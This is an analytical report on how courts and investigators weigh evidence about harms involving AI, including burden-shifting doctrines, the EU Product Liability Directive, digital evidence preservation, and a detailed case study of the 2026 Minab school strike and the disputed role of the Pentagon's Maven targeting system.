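The balance of probabilities means a probability above 50 percent. The other two standards have no official number, but the criminal standard is much higher because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. If it is k times as bad, a court does the least harm by convicting only when the probability of guilt is above k/(k + 1). The 18th-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. With k = 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. In a civil case, wrongly making a company pay is about as bad as wrongly leaving a victim unpaid, so k is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent.

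UN investigators use the reasonable-grounds standard, which is met when reliable information, consistent with other material, would lead a prudent person to believe something happened. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025) records that the mission on Iran had sent the government 36 requests for information and received five replies. The Council's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) records 44 requests and 12 replies, none of which contained the underlying information the mission had asked for. Israel did not answer a request about air strikes. The mission interviewed more than 400 people instead. Where it still lacked enough evidence to meet its standard, it called for further investigation rather than draw a conclusion.

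A low standard of proof makes it easier to reach a finding against an operator that withholds evidence, but equally against one that has none to give. Courts have also developed rules that depend on which side controls the evidence.

### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On October 22, 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (1949) had to decide whether Albania was responsible, although Albania controlled the coast and most of the evidence about what its lookouts had seen.

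Britain argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help. Its main witness, a naval officer named Kovacic, said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers shortly before the explosions. The Court held that even if this was true, it did not prove that the ships had laid the mines off Albania. It treated what other people had told Kovacic as allegation. The Court required more certainty for an accusation this serious, so it never determined who had laid the mines.

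The Court then considered whether Albania had at least known about the mines. It held that a state's control over its waters neither proves that the state knew nor shifts the burden of proof to it. But such control often prevents the victim from obtaining direct proof, so the Court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence." The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

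Several facts pointed to the same conclusion:

- Albania was watching the channel closely. Its guns had fired toward British cruisers in May, and its lookouts had orders to report every movement.
- Both sides agreed that the mines were recent, so someone had laid them during this period of close watch.
- Experts estimated that the work took at least two hours. The nearest mine was 500 meters from the shore.
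- On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts tested whether lookouts at a monastery on the coast could detect a small, blacked-out motor ship. They could hear it at 1,800 meters and first saw it at 570.
- After the British navy found the minefield, Albania protested about the navy's presence but not about the mines, and it opened no inquiry.

The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, concluding that it must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships. Judge Zoričić disagreed, pointing out that nobody knew when the mines had been laid or what the weather had been like. He also thought Albania's odd diplomacy might reflect the inexperience of a new government.

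The Court accepted more kinds of evidence but still required the same degree of certainty. An army has similar control over the logs of its targeting software, so an outsider following the Court's reasoning would need facts that together leave only one plausible explanation. The pace of destruction in Gaza is not enough to establish that AI was used, because more aircraft or looser targeting rules could also explain it.

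The problem is harder when a case requires proof of intent. The International Court of Justice will infer an intent to commit genocide from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. Majid, in *Human-in-the-Loop or Human-in-the-Dark?*, argues that investigators cannot prove such intent without seeing an AI system's logs and training data. This claim is too strong, because Majid also describes how investigators can reconstruct intent from patterns of destruction. But when an army uses targeting software, mistakes by the software are another possible explanation for civilian deaths. Investigators could test this explanation with logs and internal reviews, which could show whether commanders knew about the mistakes and carried on.

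Britain had secrets in the Corfu case too. It refused to give the Court certain naval orders, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them. The Court did not hold this against Britain, because other evidence, such as the ships' guns being in their normal peacetime position, showed that the ships had behaved peacefully.

Three weeks after the explosions, Britain swept the channel for mines against Albania's wishes, partly to secure the evidence before anyone could remove it. The Court unanimously ruled that this violated Albania's sovereignty. It reasoned that a right to seize evidence in another country would in practice belong only to the most powerful states. It nevertheless relied on the mines found in the sweep.

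### When only the authorities know what happened

Manfredo Velásquez, a Honduran student, disappeared in September 1981. In *Velásquez Rodríguez v. Honduras* (1988), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held the state responsible without direct proof of what happened to him. It first found that the authorities had carried out or tolerated a practice of disappearances, in which 100 to 150 people vanished between 1981 and 1984. It then used witness accounts and circumstantial evidence to link his case to that practice. The Court said a state could not rely on a victim's lack of evidence when only the state could supply it.

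How much a pattern proves about one case depends on how common the pattern is. If an insurer's software scores 95 percent of claims, it very probably scored a particular patient's claim. If it scores only 10 percent, the patient needs evidence about her own claim.

The European Court of Human Rights shifts the burden of explanation to the authorities when they alone know what happened. For instance, if someone enters police custody healthy and comes out injured, the state must give a convincing explanation.

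In 2014 the European court applied similar reasoning in the cases of two men, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, who said the CIA had held them at a secret prison in Poland. According to a summary of the judgments on the legal research site Lexploria, Poland withheld documents even though the court had offered to keep them confidential. The court ruled that this breached Poland's duty to cooperate with it. Adam Bodnar of the Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, a Polish rights group, said the court had accepted the men's arguments because the government had not fully informed it. The judges also had flight records, a partly declassified CIA report and expert testimony, so the ruling did not rest only on Poland's silence.

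In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), which covers the downing of flight MH17 and Russian military attacks in Ukraine, the European Court of Human Rights drew inferences from the limited physical access that independent monitors had.

Both human rights courts hear cases only against states that have accepted their authority, so an insurer's customer can't use them to sue the insurer directly. An applicant also has to produce some evidence before the burden shifts, so a suspicion that software was involved would not be enough to make an army disclose its logs.

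### Destroyed evidence and state secrets

US federal courts can penalize a party that loses electronic evidence it had a duty to keep. That duty generally begins once the party can expect a lawsuit. If the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the data and nobody can restore or replace it, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. But unless the party meant to deprive its opponent of the data, the judge can't tell a jury to assume that the data was unfavorable.

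Requiring intent makes sense. If a server fails and wipes an insurer's scores, the loss is equally likely whether the scores were good or bad, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If a manager deletes them after a patient's lawyer calls, they were probably bad. But intent is hard to prove. In the Tesla case, the judge found the company negligent but was not persuaded that it had tried to destroy evidence. An insurer might also avoid any penalty by deleting every score after 30 days, as long as it had no reason to expect a lawsuit and no other law required it to keep them.

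The US government can also withhold evidence by invoking the state secrets privilege. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians killed in the crash, even though no judge had read the report. Decades later, the families obtained the declassified report and argued that it revealed negligence but no military secrets, but the courts refused to reopen the case.

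Abu Zubaydah faced the same privilege. After he won in Europe, Polish prosecutors reopened their investigation. According to the US litigation database Clearinghouse, his side tried to subpoena CIA contractors through a US federal court. The Supreme Court blocked the request in 2022. When the government successfully invokes the privilege, US courts generally treat the evidence as unavailable, as if a witness had died, and do not count its absence against the government.

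That approach avoids the main objection to drawing inferences from withheld evidence, which is that doing so punishes lawful secrecy. An army may have informants to protect whether or not its strike was lawful. If a court treated every refusal to disclose evidence as an admission, an army that had acted lawfully would have to either expose its informants or accept a false finding.

The objection is weaker when a judge or a vetted expert can examine the evidence in private. An honest operator then has much less to lose by disclosing it, so refusal is more suspicious, as the economic theory of silence predicts. Poland's refusal was therefore stronger evidence than a refusal to publish the same documents would have been. Evidence reviewed in private could still leak, and an operator may reasonably distrust a foreign court more than a domestic one.

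### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), will give people injured by defective products in the European Union more help obtaining evidence from manufacturers. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

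The directive makes both easier to prove when the manufacturer has the evidence.

1. The injured person presents enough facts to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can restrict who sees trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
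4. If the manufacturer does disclose it but proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, the injured person has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.
5. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

According to the recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which explain its articles, a manufacturer may have to compile new documents from the evidence it holds. An injured person doesn't have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. A court should also presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires. An AI system that is substantially changed by an update or continued learning counts as newly marketed, so some systems sold before December 9 could come under the new rules later.

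If a defendant refuses to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, but not that the defect caused the damage. The court separately presumes causation if the damage is typical of the defect, as a collision is typical of faulty braking software. Typical damage is harder to identify for a faulty chatbot, because a user's psychosis, for example, can have many causes.

The disclosure rule also covers only evidence the manufacturer has. Tesla denied receiving the crash snapshot until a hacker found confirmation in the car that the company had received it. A claimant who can't show that a record exists will struggle to prove that a manufacturer is withholding it. Compulsory logging helps because a claimant can then rely on the absence of a required log.

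Many people affected by AI can't use the directive:

- It applies only to products supplied or used in the course of a commercial activity. It does not mention armies by name, but an army that uses its own targeting software is not engaged in commerce, so it is almost certainly outside.
- It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to property or personal data. Lost pay, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not enough on their own, so Uber drivers could not use it to challenge their pay.
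- Only people can claim compensation, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it after a break-in.
- It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

Chatbots are a less certain case. The recitals treat AI systems as products but say that information is not a product, so a company could argue that a chatbot's harmful advice is only information. A patient whose insurer uses faulty software would also have to show that the software caused an injury, because the financial loss from a refusal to pay would not be enough on its own.

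### Preserving and checking online evidence

Outsiders can strengthen their own evidence by recording how they collected it. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, published in final form in 2022, is the UN human rights office's (OHCHR) guide to using online material in investigations.

1. The investigator saves the page's address, its source code and a dated image of the whole page, which the protocol treats as the minimum for court. She also saves the video file, any comments that help explain it, and a record of who collected it and when.
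2. She calculates a hash, a short code that software derives from the file's contents. Changing even one pixel would produce a different hash, so anyone can later check that the file is the same.
3. She stores an untouched copy and works on another. Experts recommend at least three copies on two types of storage, with one in a different place.
4. She logs everyone who handles the file. The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* notes that courts may accept evidence with an imperfect chain of custody, but judges give more weight to evidence with a strong one.
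5. She checks the source, the file and the content separately. The landscape can reveal where someone filmed the video, and the length of the shadows can reveal the time of day.

OHCHR also warns about circular reporting, in which several outlets appear to confirm a claim but all got it from the same place.

A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the investigator saved it, but not that it was genuine to begin with. AI has made this limitation more serious. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression*, the council warned that generative AI lets people create convincing false content at unprecedented speed and scale.

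A fake can also depict a real event. On June 23, 2025, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, and a video that seemed to show an explosion at the prison gate spread the same day. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later concluded that the video was AI-generated. Anyone who used it to work out what had hit the gate would have been analyzing an invented explosion.

Even a genuine video is weaker evidence when fakes are common. Suppose a strike has a 50 percent chance of producing a widely shared video, and without a strike there is a 1 percent chance that someone circulates a convincing fake. A video then has a likelihood ratio of 50. If AI raises the chance of a fake to 10 percent, the ratio falls to 5. Operators can also exploit the doubt by dismissing real footage as AI-generated.

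Investigators can restore some of a video's lost strength as evidence by obtaining the original file from the person who filmed it, or by finding the same event in a satellite image or another witness's video. WITNESS's *Reality Check* describes another source of help, the group's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which has connected journalists and human rights defenders with forensic experts since 2023. WITNESS adapted the force for Brazil's October 2026 elections.

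### How to combine evidence

To combine several pieces of evidence, an outsider can multiply the starting odds by each piece's likelihood ratio in turn. A report that merely repeats an earlier one has a ratio of 1.

Suppose an outsider thinks the odds are 1 to 4, or a 20 percent probability, that an army used AI to choose a particular target. Two newspapers then report that it did, and each report would have a likelihood ratio of 4 on its own.

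| Evidence | Calculation | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent reports | 1/4 × 4 × 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two reports from the same briefing | 1/4 × 4 × 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Two reports that share some sources | 1/4 × 4 × 2 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Three independent reports | 1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

Two independent reports would satisfy the balance of probabilities, and three would pass the 91 percent threshold derived from Blackstone. If both reports came from one briefing, they would meet neither standard. Finding out where the newspapers got their information can therefore matter as much as finding another report.

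The starting odds matter too. If they had been 1 to 20, two independent reports would have raised the probability only to about 44 percent. Evidence against the claim belongs in the same calculation, so a denial with a ratio of 0.8 would lower the 80 percent to about 76 percent.

Courts seldom use Bayes' theorem to weigh evidence, and England's Court of Appeal discouraged juries from using it in *R v Adams* (1996). The likelihood ratios are usually estimates, so the result is less precise than it looks. The calculation is more useful for checking whether someone has counted the same evidence twice, or whether a conclusion depends on one doubtful number.

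A claim that covers several levels is less certain than any of its parts. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the insurer's software scored the woman's claim, a 70 percent chance that the score, if there was one, was bad, and a 60 percent chance that a bad score would have changed the decision. Each step is more likely than not, but the probability of all three is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34 percent.

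### The least evidence needed at each level

The minimums below are an editorial judgment, not a legal rule. They are meant to approximate the balance of probabilities, and an accusation of a crime would need stronger proof.

| Level of claim | Least evidence that should satisfy a careful reader | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The operator's own document, or two independent kinds of evidence, such as a witness and a hospital record | A video of unknown origin |
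| Responsibility | An admission by the operator, or evidence that rules out the other plausible candidates | A fragment of a weapon that several armies use |
| Use of AI | A log from the case, or a first-hand insider account of it that a document or an independent source supports | A contract showing that the operator owns the system |
| Output | The stored output with a sound chain of custody; for the system's general behavior, a planted test that others can repeat | A guess based on the final decision |
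| Causal effect | For a group, a comparison with similar cases without AI under the same rules; for one case, records showing that the output changed the decision | Harm that followed the output |
| Rate | A random sample or a full count of cases, with a known denominator and a check for missed errors | The number of entries in an incident database |

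## The Minab school strike: what each kind of evidence established

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reporters, weapons experts, lawyers and UN investigators have since examined the strike, and people with knowledge of the Pentagon's inquiry have leaked some of its findings. The evidence comfortably meets the minimums above for establishing what happened and who was responsible, but it is much weaker on what AI did.

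### How many people died

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, puts the strike between about 10:00 and 10:45, during morning lessons, with 170 to 264 pupils present. Three missiles hit the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved children into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room.

Nobody has seriously disputed that the attack happened, but the death toll took months to settle. Global News (2026) reported that Iran was claiming more than 150 deaths by the mass funeral on March 3. Later that month Sara Hossain, who chairs the UN fact-finding mission on Iran, spoke of more than 168, according to GICJ's *Crimes Against Humanity and the Human Rights Impact of External Military Strikes*. In June the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва was still reporting 168 pupils and 14 teachers killed, 182 in total,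 in *Bloomberg узнал причину удара США по школе для девочек в Иране*.

The later figures are lower. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the investigators' September count as 157 dead, including 123 children, 15 of them six years old. Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, counted 156. His list of 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician adds up to 155, so at least one of his figures is slightly off.

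The toll may have fallen because early counts often include duplicates and missing people who later turn up alive. The close match between the last two counts is good confirmation only if the UN investigators compiled theirs separately. Even if they didn't, an error large enough to matter is unlikely, because Iran had more reason to exaggerate the toll than to understate it.

### Whose missiles they were

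US and Israeli officials first denied knowing about an attack on the school, according to New Lines Institute's *The Legal Implications of Targeting a Girls Elementary School in Iran*. President Trump blamed Iran. By the end of March, outsiders had two kinds of physical evidence against his claim.

The first piece of evidence was a video. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public material, worked out where it was filmed and found that it showed a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base next to the school on the day of the school strike. The video doesn't show a Tomahawk hitting the school itself.

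The second kind of evidence was wreckage. In *Photos appear to show US Tomahawk missile fragments* (2026), CNN identified a satellite antenna and a motor that moves a Tomahawk's fins. The motor was marked with the words "Made in USA" and the name of an Ohio manufacturer, Globe Motors. An expert agreed that the part was consistent with a Tomahawk and also identified what looked like a piece of the missile's jet engine.

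The pictures of the fragments came from Iran's state broadcaster, which had an interest in blaming the United States. They show the pieces on a table near the ruined school, so outsiders can't check where the pieces landed. Someone could have brought them from the base to deceive people, or rescuers could have moved them while clearing both sites. The fragments are therefore strong evidence of the type of missile but weaker evidence of which building it hit.

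Taken together, the evidence points strongly to an American strike. The United States was the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks, and it was firing them at the same city block that morning. One stray Iranian missile might have hit the school, but three are very unlikely to have done so in quick succession while American missiles were hitting the base next door.

On March 5, Reuters reported that the US military's own initial investigation had also found US forces likely responsible, as Stewart and Ali (2026) recall in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. According to CBS News' *U.N.-backed experts allege U.S. war crimes in Iran*, the preliminary assessment was that the United States had not hit the school intentionally and may have used dated intelligence. The leaked finding is more persuasive than the fragments because the investigators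 worked for the military and were contradicting the president.

On May 19 Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, told a House committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. That is close to an admission, but The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* noted in September that the military had still not officially accepted responsibility. Central Command has flatly denied a second strike that the UN mission attributes to the United States, on a sports center in the city of Lamerd. Its failure to deny the Minab strike is therefore slightly stronger evidence of US responsibility than silence usually is.

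### What anyone could have known about the building

The school building had once been part of the naval base. Satellite images analyzed by the New York Times show that between 2013 and 2016 the building was fenced off from the base, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. Later images show a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls decorated in blue and pink. The school had been online for years, and Albergotti reported in March that Reuters found it in a scan of Iranian business listings.

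According to press accounts of the preliminary inquiry, the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command used that listing to set the missiles' coordinates without checking it against current images.

The satellite images are strong evidence that the information was available, since anyone can buy old and new pictures of the site, but they don't show whether the officers who approved the strike had seen it. Albergotti's sources said that a reviewer who looked only at a current picture, with an outdated description beside it, would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The change is obvious mainly to someone who compares old and new pictures, as reporters did once they knew that a school had been hit.

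In June Bloomberg reported that an American intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets years before the war had noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded it in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the official database used for choosing targets, so the note never reached commanders. Two Russian outlets summarized the report. *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране* (Шафирко, 2026) appeared on a state-run news site, and Говорит Москва published a summary that dated the note to 2019. Both summaries describe a bureaucratic failure, even though Russian state media like to embarrass Washington and a deliberate attack would have been a more damaging story.

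If the account is correct, the US government had information for about seven years that the building was a school. That makes it harder to attribute the strike to an unavoidable gap in knowledge, but it doesn't show that anyone in the chain of approval knew.

### Accounts of AI's role

Critics blamed AI within days of the strike. The US had reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking how extensively the military was using AI in its strikes on Iran. The accounts have changed more than once since then.

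| 2026 | Account | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| March | People who compile target lists missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school | Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, speaking to Albergotti |
| June | An analyst's note about the change sat in a tool with no link to the target database | Bloomberg's sources |
| July | Warnings that the data was old went unheeded | CNN |
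| September | The Maven Smart System recommended the site, and staff trusted it too much | Bloomberg |
| October | AI helped with targeting, but a person probably made the final decision | David Petraeus, a retired general |

Maven is the Pentagon's targeting system. The military used its earlier software in Somalia and Syria. Officers can now click and drag to plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. Maven can suggest targets and help rank them, and it uses Claude to scan and summarize documents. No public account describes anything Claude wrote about the school.

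The June and July accounts fit with either of the others, since old data could have misled people, software or both. The March and September accounts appear to conflict, but they may describe different steps. People could have left the wrong label in the database, Maven could have recommended the site because of the label, and an officer could then have approved it. A Ukrainian summary of the September report, *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), mentions outdated data and satellite images alongside Maven.

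The accounts disagree mainly about how the site came to be a target that day. Albergotti's sources thought it had probably been on a list that Central Command had built up over decades. They thought AI was mostly useful for finding unknown or moving targets, not a known, fixed site like a naval base. But several of them were explaining how the US normally chooses targets, and a former official's accurate description of the usual procedure may not hold for this strike. Bloomberg's September account is about this strike, so it is more relevant if its sources had seen the evidence.

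The number of independent accounts is also unclear. Bloomberg's June sources described findings from the Pentagon inquiry. If CNN's sources and Bloomberg's September sources relied on the same inquiry, all three reports draw on the same evidence. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the claim about Maven. Petraeus left the army in 2011 and gave his opinion at a conference, so he isn't an independent source on what happened either.

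Each explanation of the strike suits someone. If analysts missed the signs, then Palantir, which makes Maven, and the officials who promoted military AI escape blame. If the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied bad data, Central Command can say that it was misled. An officer who approved the strike might prefer to say that the software recommended it, while Palantir would presumably rather people believe that staff relied on the software too much than that the software was wrong. These interests don't show that any source was lying, but nobody in the public record has yet given an account of AI's role that clearly damages their own position.

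Central Command has since tightened its procedures and now uses more AI to check its intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. The change suggests that commanders think the old checks were too weak. It is weak evidence about whether Maven contributed to the strike, because an army might add automated checks after a purely human error or an error by other software.

People can make this mistake without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly after relying on an outdated map. Just Security raises the possibility that Maven took in an old label and made it seem better supported by analysis than it was. In that case the software would not have created the error, but it could have made people less likely to catch it. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human reviewers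 can. That is plausible if the software was set up to compare old and new images or to search the internet for the address, but software that reads only the target database would repeat any error in it.

### The records that would settle it

The military could resolve most of this from its own files.

1. The target's entry in the database, with every past version. This would show when the site became a target, who last reviewed it and what they looked at.
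2. Maven's log for the site. This would show whether the system recommended it, when, from which data and with what score or rank.
3. The log of what users did. This would show who opened the file, for how long, which images were on the screen and who approved the strike.
4. Any request for automated image comparison. Albergotti's sources said that people review targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can send doubtful ones to computer vision software. They didn't know whether anyone had done so here.
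5. The launch times of the three missiles. These would show whether anyone could have reassessed the target after the first one hit.

Maven's log is the most important of these for determining AI's role in the strike, because "recommended" could mean several things. The software might have identified the building as a new target from images, in which case there might have been no strike without Maven. It might have chosen the building from hundreds of sites already on a list. Or it might have placed the building high in a ranking that officers would have worked through to the end anyway, in which case the strike would almost certainly have happened without Maven.

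To estimate the effect in the middle case, an investigator could compare the sites on the old list that Maven recommended with those it did not. Suppose the list had 1,000 sites and Maven recommended 600 of them. On the first day, the military struck 540 of the recommended sites, or 90 percent, and 120 of the other 400, or 30 percent. If the two groups were otherwise alike, and a recommendation never discouraged officers from striking a site, then two-thirds of the strikes on recommended sites would not have happened that day without the recommendation. The real share would probably be lower, because the software probably tends to recommend sites that officers would have picked themselves.

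Without the logs, the best evidence that the military used Maven in the Minab strike may be how widely it used the system. Hudson's figure, that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, makes it probable that the system supported this one, even without Bloomberg's sources. But "supported" might mean only that the strike appeared on a Maven map. The targets for the first morning of the war may also have gone through a different process from the thousands that followed.

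### What the UN mission found

The UN mission's report (A/HRC/63/61) is dated September 14 and received wide coverage three days later. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe, its usual standard, that the United States had carried out the strikes on the school and on the sports center in Lamerd, and that both strikes were war crimes.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack" that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian property, according to the wording quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). News reports described the finding more broadly. The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* said the US was accused of "targeting" a school, which many readers will take to mean that it knowingly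 aimed at children. The headline of Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) presents the finding as settled fact.

Launching an indiscriminate attack is a different crime from intentionally attacking civilians. Indiscriminate attacks include those that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective. The mission concluded that the US had failed to do "everything feasible to verify that it was a military objective" (Lotz 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Reuters reported that the mission also found that US forces had acted recklessly. Both conclusions can be true even if no one knew that the building was a school.

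Lawyers disagree about whether a failure to check is enough for a war crime. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says that failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but a gross failure can be evidence of the intent, knowledge or recklessness that a war crime requires. Lawfare also argued that sufficient recklessness could make those responsible guilty. Just Security, writing months before the mission reported, argued that even gross negligence falls short under the International Criminal Court's statute, because the court generally requires intent and knowledge. The commentary in Opinio Juris calls the mission's war crimes analysis unconvincing, although its author has no doubt that the US committed war crimes elsewhere in the conflict.

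The leaked facts don't fit the word "indiscriminate" well. If officers chose coordinates for one particular building, they directed the attack at a specific target but were wrong about what it was. The mission's conclusion is easier to defend if they had reason to doubt the building's label and didn't check it. CNN's account may imply that warnings reached the people planning the strike, which would support a finding of recklessness. If the only warning was a note in a disconnected tool, it would not support that finding, because the planners could not have consciously disregarded a warning they never received.

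A US military court could consider the lesser charge of dereliction of duty. According to Just Security, this is more realistic because prosecutors would have to prove only that a particular service member had a duty to check the target, knew or should have known of that duty, and neglected it. They would still have to identify that person, and only the database's review history is likely to show who it was.

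The finding does not depend on AI, because officers had the same duty to verify the target whether it came from Maven or from a list compiled years earlier. The mission cannot prosecute anyone. Its report goes to the Human Rights Council for discussion, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

The mission acknowledged that it lacked full disclosure of the Pentagon's inquiry and had received no reply from the US government, despite writing three times and trying to meet officials. That silence is weak evidence of what the Pentagon's files contain, because the Trump administration had withdrawn from the Human Rights Council in 2025 and would probably have ignored the letters even if the files had cleared it.

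### The Pentagon's unpublished report

The administration's public position has been inconsistent. In June Trump said of the strike that "nobody did that on purpose" and that "mistakes are made," which sounds like an acknowledgment. The same month, Говорит Москва reported in a headline that he had denied US involvement. In September, the White House and the Pentagon did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the UN findings.

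The military began a full investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. By June 19 the investigation was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). On July 13 Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week, but they didn't get them. That month CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

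In mid-October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would stay unpublished until at least November 3, the date of the midterm elections. The report had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) quoted an analyst who thought the administration didn't want to remind voters of the deaths. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the report.

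The delay in releasing the report is not evidence about AI. The Pentagon is clearly withholding evidence, and a delay timed to an election is easier to explain if the findings are embarrassing. But the leaked account of old data and missed checks is embarrassing enough to explain the delay by itself, so the Pentagon would have had the same reason to wait whether or not the report criticizes Maven.

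The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV also claims in *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) that officials involved in the inquiry said the US knew within hours that it was responsible. If so, officials who suggested otherwise in the following days were either uninformed or misleading the public. Iran's government has an obvious interest in that claim, which could be checked by comparing the time of the military's first damage assessment with the time of each public statement.

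### Confidence at each level

The ratings below are editorial judgments based on the evidence public by early December 2026.

| Level of claim | Best evidence | Date | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | UN investigators' count of 157 dead, including 123 children, close to the local prosecutor's 156 | September | Very high for the strike, high for the approximate toll |
| Responsibility | Video and fragments of Tomahawks, the leaked preliminary finding and Cooper's testimony | March to May | Very high |
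| Use of AI | Bloomberg's report on Maven, and Maven's use in almost all US strikes in Iran | September | Probable, but no log or named first-hand witness |
| Output | Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site | September | Uncertain, since it rests on one outlet's sources and "recommended" is ambiguous |
| Causal effect | Bloomberg's report that staff trusted Maven too much | September | Open, since the site may already have been on a target list |
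| Rate | None, because nobody has published how many of the 13,500 strikes relied on outdated data or hit the wrong target | None | Unknown |
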